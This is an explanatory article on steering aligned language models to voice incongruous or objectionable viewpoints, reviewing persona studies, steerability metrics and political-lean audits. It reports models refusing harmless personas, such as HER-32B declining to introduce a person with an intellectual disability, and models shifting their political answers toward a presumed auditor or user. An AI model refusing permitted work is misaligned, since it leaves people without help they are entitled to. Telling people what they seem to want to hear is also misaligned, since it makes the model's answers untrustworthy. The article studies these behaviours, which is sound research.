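# Steering aligned language models toward incongruous or objectionable viewpoints

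## What does it mean to steer a language model toward a viewpoint?

Steering a language model toward a viewpoint means writing a prompt that makes its output express that viewpoint, usually by asking it to speak as a person who holds it. A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model can write as a trade unionist in one conversation and as a factory owner in the next. Researchers use steering to simulate survey respondents and debates, and novelists and game designers use it to voice characters.

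Most of the models researchers use are aligned, meaning that developers have trained them further to be helpful, honest and harmless. An aligned model has a default manner and preferences, which a prompt has to overcome to make it speak as a different person. Models have particular trouble portraying people whose views are unusual for their group and people whose views the training discouraged.

### From text predictor to assistant

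In pre-training, as Türkoğlu (2026) describes it in *Large Language Models*, a network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model has not been trained to answer questions or be polite, so when given the first half of a forum argument, it continues the argument.

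A network needs some internal model of angry posters to predict what one will write next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that base models therefore learn to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, drawn from the real people, fictional people and machines in their training text. A base model isn't neutral, since some views are far better represented on the web than others, but its developers have not yet trained it toward any one persona.

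The later stages of training, together called post-training, push the model toward certain kinds of answers. The first stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to produce those answers. Preference training follows, and uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

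Direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to produce the same result without a reward model. Each training item is a request with one preferred and one rejected answer, and each update favours the preferred answer while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. Developers now often use these methods in sequence. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

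Post-training is small compared with pre-training. InstructGPT is an early RLHF model that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Türkoğlu reports that, for the largest version, SFT and RLHF together took less than 2% of the computation used for pre-training. About 40 people, mostly English speakers, supplied the judgements used in post-training. Yet those labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

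Post-training gives a language model a default speaker, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers and weaken inaccurate or harmful ones. This weakening makes the model less likely to express some viewpoints. The effect may extend beyond what the Assistant itself says. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is near zero in base models, emerges in post-training, and then also affects the model's predictions of what the *user* will write. This is a problem for anyone who wants the model to speak as someone else, though how much of it comes from preference training in particular is a separate causal question.

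### Persona prompts and steerability

A persona prompt describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person. A short one might read:

> You are a politically liberal woman who believes the United States should greatly increase the size of its military. In two sentences, what do you think of the new defence budget?

The model predicts each token from the text before it, including the prompt, so a prompt can steer the output without changing the model's weights. The phrase "politically liberal" makes some continuations more likely and the clause about the military makes others more likely, and in this example the two have opposing effects.

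Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts from 47 earlier papers in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found three common formats. Some prompts address the model directly ("You are..."), some describe a third person ("Think of..."), and some supply part of an interview in which the respondent has already stated their gender or race. Prompts also differ in whether they name the group ("a Hispanic woman") or imply it ("Ms. Garcia").

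Steerability is how reliably the output takes on the viewpoint that the prompt specifies. Researchers turn this into a number in two rather different ways. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measure how far a prompt moves the model. They tell it to abide by *k* principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and then ask whether it would say various other statements about the same trait. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

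$$\gamma^{+}_{k}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{+})-W(p^{+}_{k},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the model's default answers, $p^{+}_{k}$ is the distribution after steering, and $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the distributions if every answer were at one extreme or the other. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The numerator measures how much closer steering moves the answers to the target, and the denominator puts every trait on the same scale.

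*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the model's output remains from what the user asked for. The task is rewriting text, for example to make it harder to read, but the definition also applies to opinions.

Displacement and proximity can give different results. Suppose a model's default position is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (against a policy) to 1 (for it). A prompt for a strong supporter moves it to 0.9, and a prompt for a strong opponent moves it to 0.5. Displacement is 0.2 in both cases, but the supporter is 0.1 from its target, while the opponent is at the neutral midpoint, 0.5 from its target.

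The example also shows why a model's default opinion, the answer it gives with no persona, differs from its steerability. Miehling and colleagues treat a skewed starting point and resistance to movement as separate effects, and a model can have either without the other. The default is also a poor predictor of which side will be easier to reach. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that models were more steerable toward the stance they had picked in a multiple-choice survey only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

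Steerability also differs from sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests for sycophancy, with and without an assigned persona, using prompts in which a user states an opinion and adds "Don't you agree?" The two properties lead to different responses when the user and the persona disagree. If a user who has just denounced tariffs asks for a speech by a protectionist, a steerable model argues for tariffs, while a sycophantic one softens the speech to suit the user. The properties are harder to distinguish when the requested viewpoint is the user's own, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no clear boundary between sycophancy and personalization. A test of steerability is therefore easier to interpret when the user reveals no opinion.

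### Unusual views and discouraged views

An incongruous persona holds a view that is less common in its demographic group than outside it. The standard example is a liberal who wants a larger military, which is not a harmful view. Because the definition compares groups, a persona can be incongruous even when most of its group shares its view. In a 29-country survey, Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), just over half of men and about two-thirds of women agreed that things would work better with more women in responsible positions. A man who agrees is incongruous by this definition, even though most men agree with him.

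An objectionable viewpoint is one that a model's training discourages it from expressing, such as prejudice, conspiracy belief or cruelty. How many people hold it doesn't matter. King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) reports that 31% of Gen Z men in the same survey think a wife should always obey her husband. Training against sexist answers plausibly discourages a model from endorsing that view. But a young man who holds it is congruous, because it is more common among Gen Z men than in the other groups King's College London reports.

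A persona of a Baby Boomer woman with the same belief is both incongruous and objectionable. Only 6% of Baby Boomer women agree with the belief, compared with 13% of Baby Boomer men and 18% of Gen Z women.

The two difficulties may have different causes. A model could fail on the liberal hawk because its training text often pairs "liberal" with the opposite stance, and a base model would have that problem too. Failure on the young man seems more likely to come from post-training. If an experiment uses only personas with both features, like the Baby Boomer woman, researchers can't separate the two causes.

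### Four ways of failing

Ask a model to be that Baby Boomer woman and to say what makes a good marriage. It can go wrong in four ways.

- It can refuse, by declining the role or by answering that it is an AI and has no views on marriage.
- It can soften. She now says that some couples are happy with traditional roles, so long as both partners feel heard.
- It can revert to the group stereotype, and have her say what most women her age would say, that marriage is a partnership of equals.
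- It can produce a caricature. The opinion is right, but she delivers it from behind an apron, with a Bible verse and a pie in the oven, and has no other features.

A model can refuse a role partly or completely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) grade each reply as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI), or no role-play. Partial role-play occurs even with harmless roles. Models told to be a lawyer typically offered legal help while describing themselves as language models. Lutz and colleagues had to discard replies in which a model dropped its demographic persona and answered as an assistant.

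Survey researchers call softening "harmlessness bias". *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) takes this term, which describes a drift toward socially desirable answers, from work by Sun and colleagues. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that simulated Americans in that work matched real ones fairly well on neutral questions but diverged more on race, gender equality and identity politics.

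Reversion is a failure in which a model argues for the stance typical of a persona's group even though the prompt specified the opposite one. Liu and colleagues observed that models sometimes did this when given incongruous personas.

Lutz and colleagues found evidence of caricature. Although all their prompts were in English, models wrote up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and biographies for Hispanic personas in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. Chang and colleagues would call this a side effect, a change along a dimension that nobody asked to change.

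Some of these failures are easier to catch than others. Refusals are easy to count, and a judge asked which side a statement supports will catch reversion. But that judge will also accept a caricature, or a softened answer that still supports the intended side. A model can therefore score high on a two-sided steerability test even if many of its answers are softened or caricatured.

### Who needs faithful personas

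The largest research use is survey simulation, also called silicon sampling. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic backstories taken from real survey respondents, and its answers reproduced the distribution of human answers and the correlations between questions. Later results have been less favorable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which simulated samples vary too little and make the groups they represent look more uniform than they are. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) links the problem to RLHF, which it says produces overly sanitized output that under-represents the attitudes and biases of real populations.

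Other researchers use language models in agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, to study behaviour such as the spread of opinions. If simulated dissenters drifted back to the language model's default view, the population would converge for reasons unrelated to the theory being tested.

Fiction writers need a character who stays consistent for a whole story. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) points out that measures of this kind of consistency don't transfer to surveys, where the model has to pick a specific answer based on a partial profile.

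Users who only want to know how a population's answers are distributed can ask the model to estimate the distribution directly (estimation) instead of having it answer as one person after another and pooling the results (emulation). According to work that *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites, models are better at describing a group's distribution than at simulating it. Estimation doesn't help users who want to know what a particular individual would think. Researchers have built agents from interviews with real people for that purpose.

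This matters because people who defy their group's stereotype are not rare. In a Pew Research Center political survey, Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. One belief in ten is a low bar, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of partisans are moderates. But a simulator that gave every liberal and conservative the expected answer on all ten would get at least one answer wrong for nearly half of them. The same pattern can appear in a single question. In the Ipsos survey, 53% of men and 35% of women said that efforts for women's equality now go so far as to discriminate against men. A panel of simulated women who all gave the stereotypical answer would leave out the view of more than a third of real women.

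## Do models misrepresent people whose views cut across stereotypes?

Models did misrepresent such people in the experiment that introduced the term "incongruous persona". Liu and colleagues had seven language models write statements on behalf of people whose stated view either fitted or clashed with their demographic group. The models took the side opposite the person's stated view considerably more often when that view clashed with the group, and the gap was widest in politics. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the results describe systems from 2023. The design is still worth examining because it isolates the effect of the group label, and because readers can easily draw a conclusion about preference training that the data don't support.

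### Building personas from survey answers

The personas come from the American Trends Panel, a standing Pew survey of US adults that records respondents' demographics and answers. The researchers chose three pairs of demographics (liberal and conservative, white and black, male and female) and twenty stances for each pair, sixty in all.

To find the stances, they took questions with ordered answers, such as a scale from "very good for society" to "very bad for society", and turned the two ends of each scale into opposing stances. They ranked these by how far apart the two groups in a pair were and kept the most divisive ones. They dropped any stance that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents agreed with. They also dropped any stance with less than 5% support in one of the groups, so that incongruous personas would be uncommon but not self-contradictory or vanishingly rare.

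Each stance then appears with both groups in its pair. Someone who wants a much larger military appears once as a conservative (congruous) and once as a liberal (incongruous). A third version, the base persona, has the stance but no group. Every comparison therefore holds the stance fixed. If a stance is hard for a model to voice, because the wording is awkward or because training discourages the view, both the congruous and incongruous scores should fall, and the difference between them still reflects the group label.

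The prompt asked the model to suppose that such a person exists and to write statements that the person would agree with but others might not. This is milder than full role-play because the model describes a third person's opinions rather than speaking as that person. For personas with a group, the researchers used two versions of the prompt, one naming the group first and one naming the stance first. Including the prompt for the base persona, there were five prompts per stance. The researchers sampled 50 statements from each prompt, which gave 250 per stance for each model and 105,000 in total.

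Six of the seven models are built on Meta's Llama 2. Two are Llama-2-chat models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained with RLHF. The other four are open Tülu 2 models, one trained with SFT only and one with DPO at each of those sizes. The seventh model is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-4 judged whether each statement was more likely to support the requested stance or the opposing one. The steerability score is the percentage of statements it assigned to the requested stance, so statements unrelated to the issue would score around 50%.

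To check GPT-4 as a judge, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,200 statements from twelve of the stances. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones with an F1 score of 96.3% (F1 combines precision and recall) and a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). The crowdworkers agreed with one another much less, with average kappas between 0.175 and 0.429 depending on which model wrote the statements. This is probably partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all items deserve the same label. A bigger worry is that the researchers left out ambiguous statements and everything from the two SFT-only models, which scored lowest overall and whose output sometimes strayed from the topic. The judge is therefore well tested only on clear statements from the other models.

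### A gap of 9.7 points, mostly from politics

Averaged over the seven models, the steerability scores (in percent) were:

| Topic | No group given | Congruous | Incongruous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The last column gives the congruous score minus the incongruous score. The mean of the three gaps is $(16.6+7.9+4.7)/3 = 9.7$ percentage points, which is the study's headline figure. The gap varies widely, and is three and a half times as large for politics as for gender. In politics, the error rate more than triples, from 7.5% of statements on the wrong side for congruous personas to 24.1% for incongruous ones.

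The gap comes mostly from the clashing groups. In the column for personas with no group, political stances score 91.6. Adding a matching group raises the score only to 92.5, while adding a clashing group instead lowers it by 15.7 points. So the models could express these stances well when the prompt contained nothing else, but adding "politically liberal" or "politically conservative" was enough to make many of their statements depart from the stance.

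The effect appeared across many stances. Of the 140 pairs of a model and a political stance, 101 showed a statistically significant difference between the congruous and incongruous versions, and another 16 showed a difference of at least five points that was not statistically significant. The difference tended to be larger for stances on which the real groups are further apart, and the distance between the groups accounted for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.325). One would expect this pattern if the models had learned how strongly each group leans and the group label shifted their responses in proportion.

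GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable of the seven models, and it had almost no gap between congruous and incongruous personas on race (99.4 against 98.1) or gender (98.0 against 98.6). In politics, however, it scored 100.0 for congruous personas and 83.5 for incongruous ones, which means it got about one in six statements wrong for partisans with atypical views.

Models typically err by reverting to the group's usual stance. Liu and colleagues give the example of a conservative who advocates a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. The output reads, "I believe in the importance of enforcing our immigration laws", and continues with border security. The study doesn't report what share of the failures look like this. Because the judge had to choose one of two sides, a vague or off-topic statement could also count as a failure.

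### Preference training didn't consistently widen the gap

By most measures, the RLHF models were easier to steer than the others, though a quick reader of the study's abstract might conclude that RLHF made models worse at portraying unusual people, because the abstract mentions a finding about RLHF next to the incongruity gap. Averaged over all sixty stances, steerability was 90.3% for the RLHF models, 87.8% for the DPO models and 81.1% for the SFT-only models. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to better instruction-following in general.

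Those three averages are for stances with no group attached, so they don't bear on incongruity at all. For that, one has to work out the gap for each model from its separate scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo has no counterpart trained by another method, which leaves six models:

| Model | Training | Congruous, politics | Incongruous, politics | Political gap | Mean gap, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
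| Llama-2-chat 7B | RLHF | 93.4 | 78.7 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 93.5 | 69.5 | 24.0 | 15.1 |
| Tülu 2 7B | SFT | 90.0 | 63.8 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | RLHF | 94.1 | 78.5 | 15.6 | 9.7 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 90.6 | 81.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Tülu 2 70B | SFT | 86.3 | 75.6 | 10.7 | 6.6 |

At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF model's political gap is slightly more than half the SFT model's. At 70 billion, it is about 1.5 times the SFT model's. Because the direction of the difference changes with model size, it is hard to explain the problem simply as an effect of preference training.

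RLHF and SFT are also hard to compare, because Meta's chat models and the Tülu models were trained on different data. The SFT and DPO versions of Tülu allow a cleaner comparison. The DPO version has a slightly smaller political gap at both sizes (by 2.2 and 1.6 points), but the reported margins of error are too wide to distinguish these differences from zero. The direction is mixed on race and gender. Averaged over both sizes and all three topics, the gap is 10.0 points for RLHF, 10.6 for DPO and 10.7 for SFT, so the three methods barely differ.

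In absolute terms, each preference-trained model did represent incongruous personas better than the SFT-only model of the same size, on every topic and at both sizes. In 2024, someone trying to steer a model toward a liberal hawk persona would have gotten better results with either kind of preference training than with SFT alone.

Size seems to have mattered more than training method within the Tülu family, where the political gap was smaller in the larger models, falling from 26.2 to 10.7 points for SFT and from 24.0 to 9.1 for DPO. Llama-2-chat didn't improve with size, and six models are too few to explain why. The study also included no base model, so it can't show whether post-training caused the gap or whether the gap already existed after pre-training.

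### Gains that favoured some stances

Training affected how easily the models could be steered toward different stances. The RLHF models' advantage over the SFT models was larger for stances associated in the survey with liberals or women than for those associated with conservatives or men. The scores for individual stances, again with no group in the prompt, show that this wasn't a uniform shift to the left.

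| Stance | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8 | 81.6 | 76.8 |
| Advocates a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants | 82.0 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| Prioritises border security and stronger enforcement | 84.0 | 88.4 | 79.8 |
| The US military should be greatly reduced | 85.4 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
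| The US military should be greatly increased | 87.2 | 90.4 | 96.0 |

On the size of the military, the RLHF models scored 8.8 points higher than the SFT models for both stances. On same-sex marriage, they scored 15.4 points higher for the favourable stance but no higher for the hostile one. On immigration, they scored lower than the SFT models for the enforcement stance. The results are uneven on topics where a labeller might see one side as unkind to a minority. Liu and colleagues suspect that such controversial social stances account for most of the pattern.

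This pattern concerns objectionable viewpoints, not incongruous ones. It also seems to depend on what the preference data rewarded. The DPO models, which were trained on different preference judgements from Llama-2-chat, gained slightly more on the hostile stance than on the favourable one.

### Narrower voices, and somewhat less caricature

A score based on which side a statement takes doesn't show whether fifty statements all make the same point. To check for this repetition, the researchers measured semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of statements from the same prompt. They included only statements that the judge had placed on the requested side.

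The more steerable models produced less diverse statements. The SFT-only models scored 0.522 and 0.535 for diversity, the DPO models 0.431 and 0.478, and the RLHF models 0.353 and 0.415, with the smaller model first in each case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable of the seven, scored 0.186. It also scored far below the others on a second measure, which checks whether pairs of statements imply or contradict each other, because its statements largely restated one another. This is a problem for survey simulation, since a hundred simulated liberal hawks who all give the same reason for wanting a bigger military tell a researcher very little about real liberal hawks.

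Incongruous personas were slightly less varied than congruous ones (0.416 against 0.431) and less exaggerated (0.114 against 0.146). The exaggeration score measures how far a statement leans toward language the model associates with the group rather than with the stance. Liu and colleagues expected the lower exaggeration, since a liberal who argues for more military spending has fewer occasions to use stock liberal phrases.

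The measure leaves out every statement that took the wrong stance, and among incongruous personas those are the statements most likely to be stereotyped. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that models stereotype these personas less. It does support a suggestion by Cheng and colleagues, whose work on caricature supplied the measure, that describing a simulated person with several facets makes them less of a cliché, though only for statements that get the stance right.

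### Survey answers barely predict steerability

A simpler test of steerability would be to give a model the survey and see which answers it prefers. The researchers put the original Pew questions to each model and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The preferred stance matched the more steerable one 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The probability of choosing an answer explained only 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018, p = 0.033), a relationship that is statistically detectable but too weak to be useful in practice.

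An audit of default opinions is therefore no substitute for a test with the personas that a simulation will actually use.

### What the design leaves out

The most serious limitation is the forced choice between two opposing stances, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a binary setting can itself encourage stereotyped output. This format excludes people with mixed or moderate positions. Mixed statements must go to one side or the other, so a softened answer can pass or fail more or less by accident. In the human check, one statement supported letting undocumented immigrants become citizens after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 assigned it to the advocate of citizenship, while human annotators thought it more likely to come from someone who favoured enforcement.

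Models also struggled to express some stances even when the prompt named no group. Several of the gender items deny that something is a cause. One, for example, denies that higher standards for female candidates explain why few women hold high office. On that item, the RLHF models scored 50.2% with no group in the prompt, and the DPO and SFT models did little better. Adding a group that clashes with the stance can't lower such scores much, which may partly explain the small average gap for gender.

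The personas had only two components, and writing one short statement is much easier than staying in character for an interview or a debate. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller on harder tasks. It could be larger because the model would have more chances to drift out of character, or smaller because a detailed biography could explain why a particular liberal favors a strong military.

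### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment with its original prompts on newer models. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up, and it uses the same vocabulary and also draws on the American Trends Panel. The researchers mainly wanted to develop a new training method, but they first tested plain prompting on three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models received a short description of a real respondent, with details such as ideology and income, and had to pick the answer that person had given.

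With plain prompts, the three models were only slightly more accurate on congruous cases (28.6%, 29.3% and 28.5%) than on incongruous ones (28.4%, 27.8% and 26.8%). The gap was larger for politics, at 17.9% against 12.3%.

These figures are weak evidence about whether the 2024 result holds up. The prompt never states the respondent's unusual view, so the model has to guess it, which tests prediction rather than steering. Chu and colleagues also count a case as incongruous whenever the answer differs from the group's most common one, which includes about 61% of their cases. All three models got exactly the same political scores, 17.9 and 12.3, which is hard to explain unless they gave the same answer nearly every time. With accuracy that low, the models show little skill that incongruity could disrupt.

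Other studies suggest that models infer a person's unstated views from their group. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), simulated groups varied far less than real ones, and minority opinions within them shrank or disappeared. The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that party identification explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers from GPT-6.1-Sol as in answers from people. Guessing the typical view is defensible when a model has no other information, at least for one person at a time. Ignoring a view that the prompt states is a worse failure, and only the 2024 design tests for it directly.

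*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined a related case, in which simulated users stated which group they belonged to and then mentioned interests stereotypical of a different group. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which group the model associated with each user. Stereotypes generally had less influence once a user had stated a group. But for some users of the Gemma model, such as white and non-binary users, the probe picked the group suggested by their interests more often than the one they had stated.

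In that case the content overrode the label, the reverse of what happened in the persona experiment. Both results are consistent with models resolving a mismatch in favour of the more familiar combination, rather than always favouring the label or the content. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, likewise found that how far a model shifts toward a user's stated opinion doesn't predict how far it shifts in response to the user's identity.

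### Personas who are bad at something

People can differ from a model's predictions in ability as well as opinion. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to play a middle-school student who is poor at mathematics. Teaching software could use such a persona to help pupils learn by spotting and explaining a simulated classmate's mistakes. Being bad at mathematics neither contradicts a demographic stereotype nor offends anyone, but it conflicts with the model's tendency to give correct answers.

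A one-sentence instruction had no effect in early trials, so the researchers wrote a detailed one. It describes a student who makes careless errors, second-guesses, counts on fingers and gets anxious, and tells the model to make realistic mistakes. Seven models then answered 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The third column of figures gives the results when the model could review and revise its answer to fit the persona better. The last column gives the range for prompts that also described the student as African American, white or Hispanic.

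| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised | Weak student, race given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 59.0–63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 49.7 | 75.0–80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 | 88.0–89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 68.0–72.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.0–95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 81.3–85.3 |
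| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When the same models played a strong student, they scored within three points of their scores with no persona. Playing a weak student was much harder. The paper's introduction states that most models lost less than 5%, but in its results four of the seven lost between 12 and 29 points. The other three models' scores hardly changed, and the score of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, didn't change at all.

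Accuracy alone understates how much the models changed. GPT-4o also rated how strongly each pair of answers contrasted in reasoning and manner, from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast), and o1 scored 2.7. When o1 plays a weak student, it hesitates and makes mistakes, then notices them, corrects them and reaches the right answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may come from training models to reflect on their errors. The result resembles softening because the persona has the right manner but the substance stays close to what the model would have produced anyway.

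Adding race had an odder effect, raising the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak student from 74% to between 88% and 90%, and that of its revised version from 27% to around 90%. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o also became more accurate with every group, while GPT-3.5 Turbo became less accurate. If stereotypes about race and ability were driving this, scores for the three groups should have differed sharply, but Claude's were within two points of one another. A simpler explanation is that adding any second attribute diluted the instruction to do badly. This could also have happened with the political personas, but it can't be the main explanation there, because adding a congruous group did no harm.

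This experiment has no correct score for a weak student, because the researchers weren't trying to match real pupils. The figures measure only how much the prompt changed each model's performance, so a model that gets 27% right may be as unrealistic as one that gets 99%.

Some models refuse to adopt certain personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model called HER-32B was asked only to write a self-introduction for a person with an intellectual disability. It sometimes refused, on the grounds that its policies forbid dehumanising or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups. Such refusals leave these people out of the simulation.

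## Which political positions can recent models be steered to?

A paragraph of instructions can move recent commercial models to either side of the main political scales, including the side opposite their default. Models end up further from the target when a persona pairs positions that seldom go together, such as left-wing economics and traditional social values, than when it pairs positions that often do. This resembles the congruity gap found in 2024, although the newer evidence comes mostly from questionnaires rather than written statements.

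### The default lean

Early results suggested that positions far from a model's default would be hard to reach. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel. They took the probability that a model gave each answer and compared this distribution with the human one, using the same Wasserstein distance as the steerability index of Miehling and colleagues. Their alignment score is

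$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions of answers to question $q$, and $N$ is the number of answer choices. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's base model davinci were about as similar to those of very conservative respondents (a score of 0.772) as to those of very liberal ones (0.768). The model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 with the conservative group and 0.711 with the liberal one, so it was closer to the liberals but further from both groups than the base model was. One reason is that it put nearly all its probability on a single answer, giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When the researchers asked the models to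 answer as members of particular groups, most moved closer to the group in question, but the gains were modest and didn't solve any of the problems with the default answers.

Later audits also find a lean to the left. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire with an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. All eight scored as economically left and socially libertarian.

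*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models had moderate overall scores only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

Models' default political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which the two American parties differ. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but changed little when the user claimed to be a university researcher.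 When asked which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time. They conclude that part of the measured lean comes from accommodating a presumed academic auditor. This is sycophancy rather than persona steering, because the prompt describes the user instead of giving the model a persona, but it suggests that the default lean is easier to overcome than the 2023 results implied.

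### One position at a time

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested persona steering on seven commercial models over a few days in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The results apply only to these versions, and developers have since released newer models.

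The researchers wrote personas for the economic left, the economic right, social authoritarians and social libertarians, each at three levels of intensity. The twelve personas were 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model in the second person ("You believe..."). The researchers put them in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Each of the seven models then rated 70 political statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of $7\times13\times70\times10=63{,}700$ answers.

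The answers place a model on four scales from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means far left on the economic scale, progress rather than tradition on the society scale, and liberty rather than authority on the government scale. The fourth scale, on foreign relations, plays little part in the results.

The prompt accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Differences in how particular models responded to particular personas accounted for another 8% and 5%, so the models differed more in their responses to steering than in their starting positions.

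Prompts account for a large share of the variance partly because the researchers chose personas that span the political range. In an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, Sakhawat and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the variance to model identity. The small share for models in the newer study is more informative, because a model whose answers didn't change with the persona would have stood out from the others, and none did.

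The models also didn't fall back on neutral answers when given extreme personas. With no persona, they chose "neutral" 37.93% of the time on average, ranging from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen. The average fell to 1.92% under the most extreme left-wing persona and below 1% under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas. Refusals were also rare in a separate check, in which Bućan and colleagues told DeepSeek that it could refuse any item and it refused 5 of 420 (1.19%). This check doesn't establish the refusal rate for the other six models, which weren't included.

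To test whether prompt length alone could move the models, the researchers gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content. It shifted the model by 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 for the four extreme political personas.

A more extreme description didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the persona one level less extreme. The models may have had little room to move further left, or safety training may have limited the most extreme answers. The experiment measured only outputs, which aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

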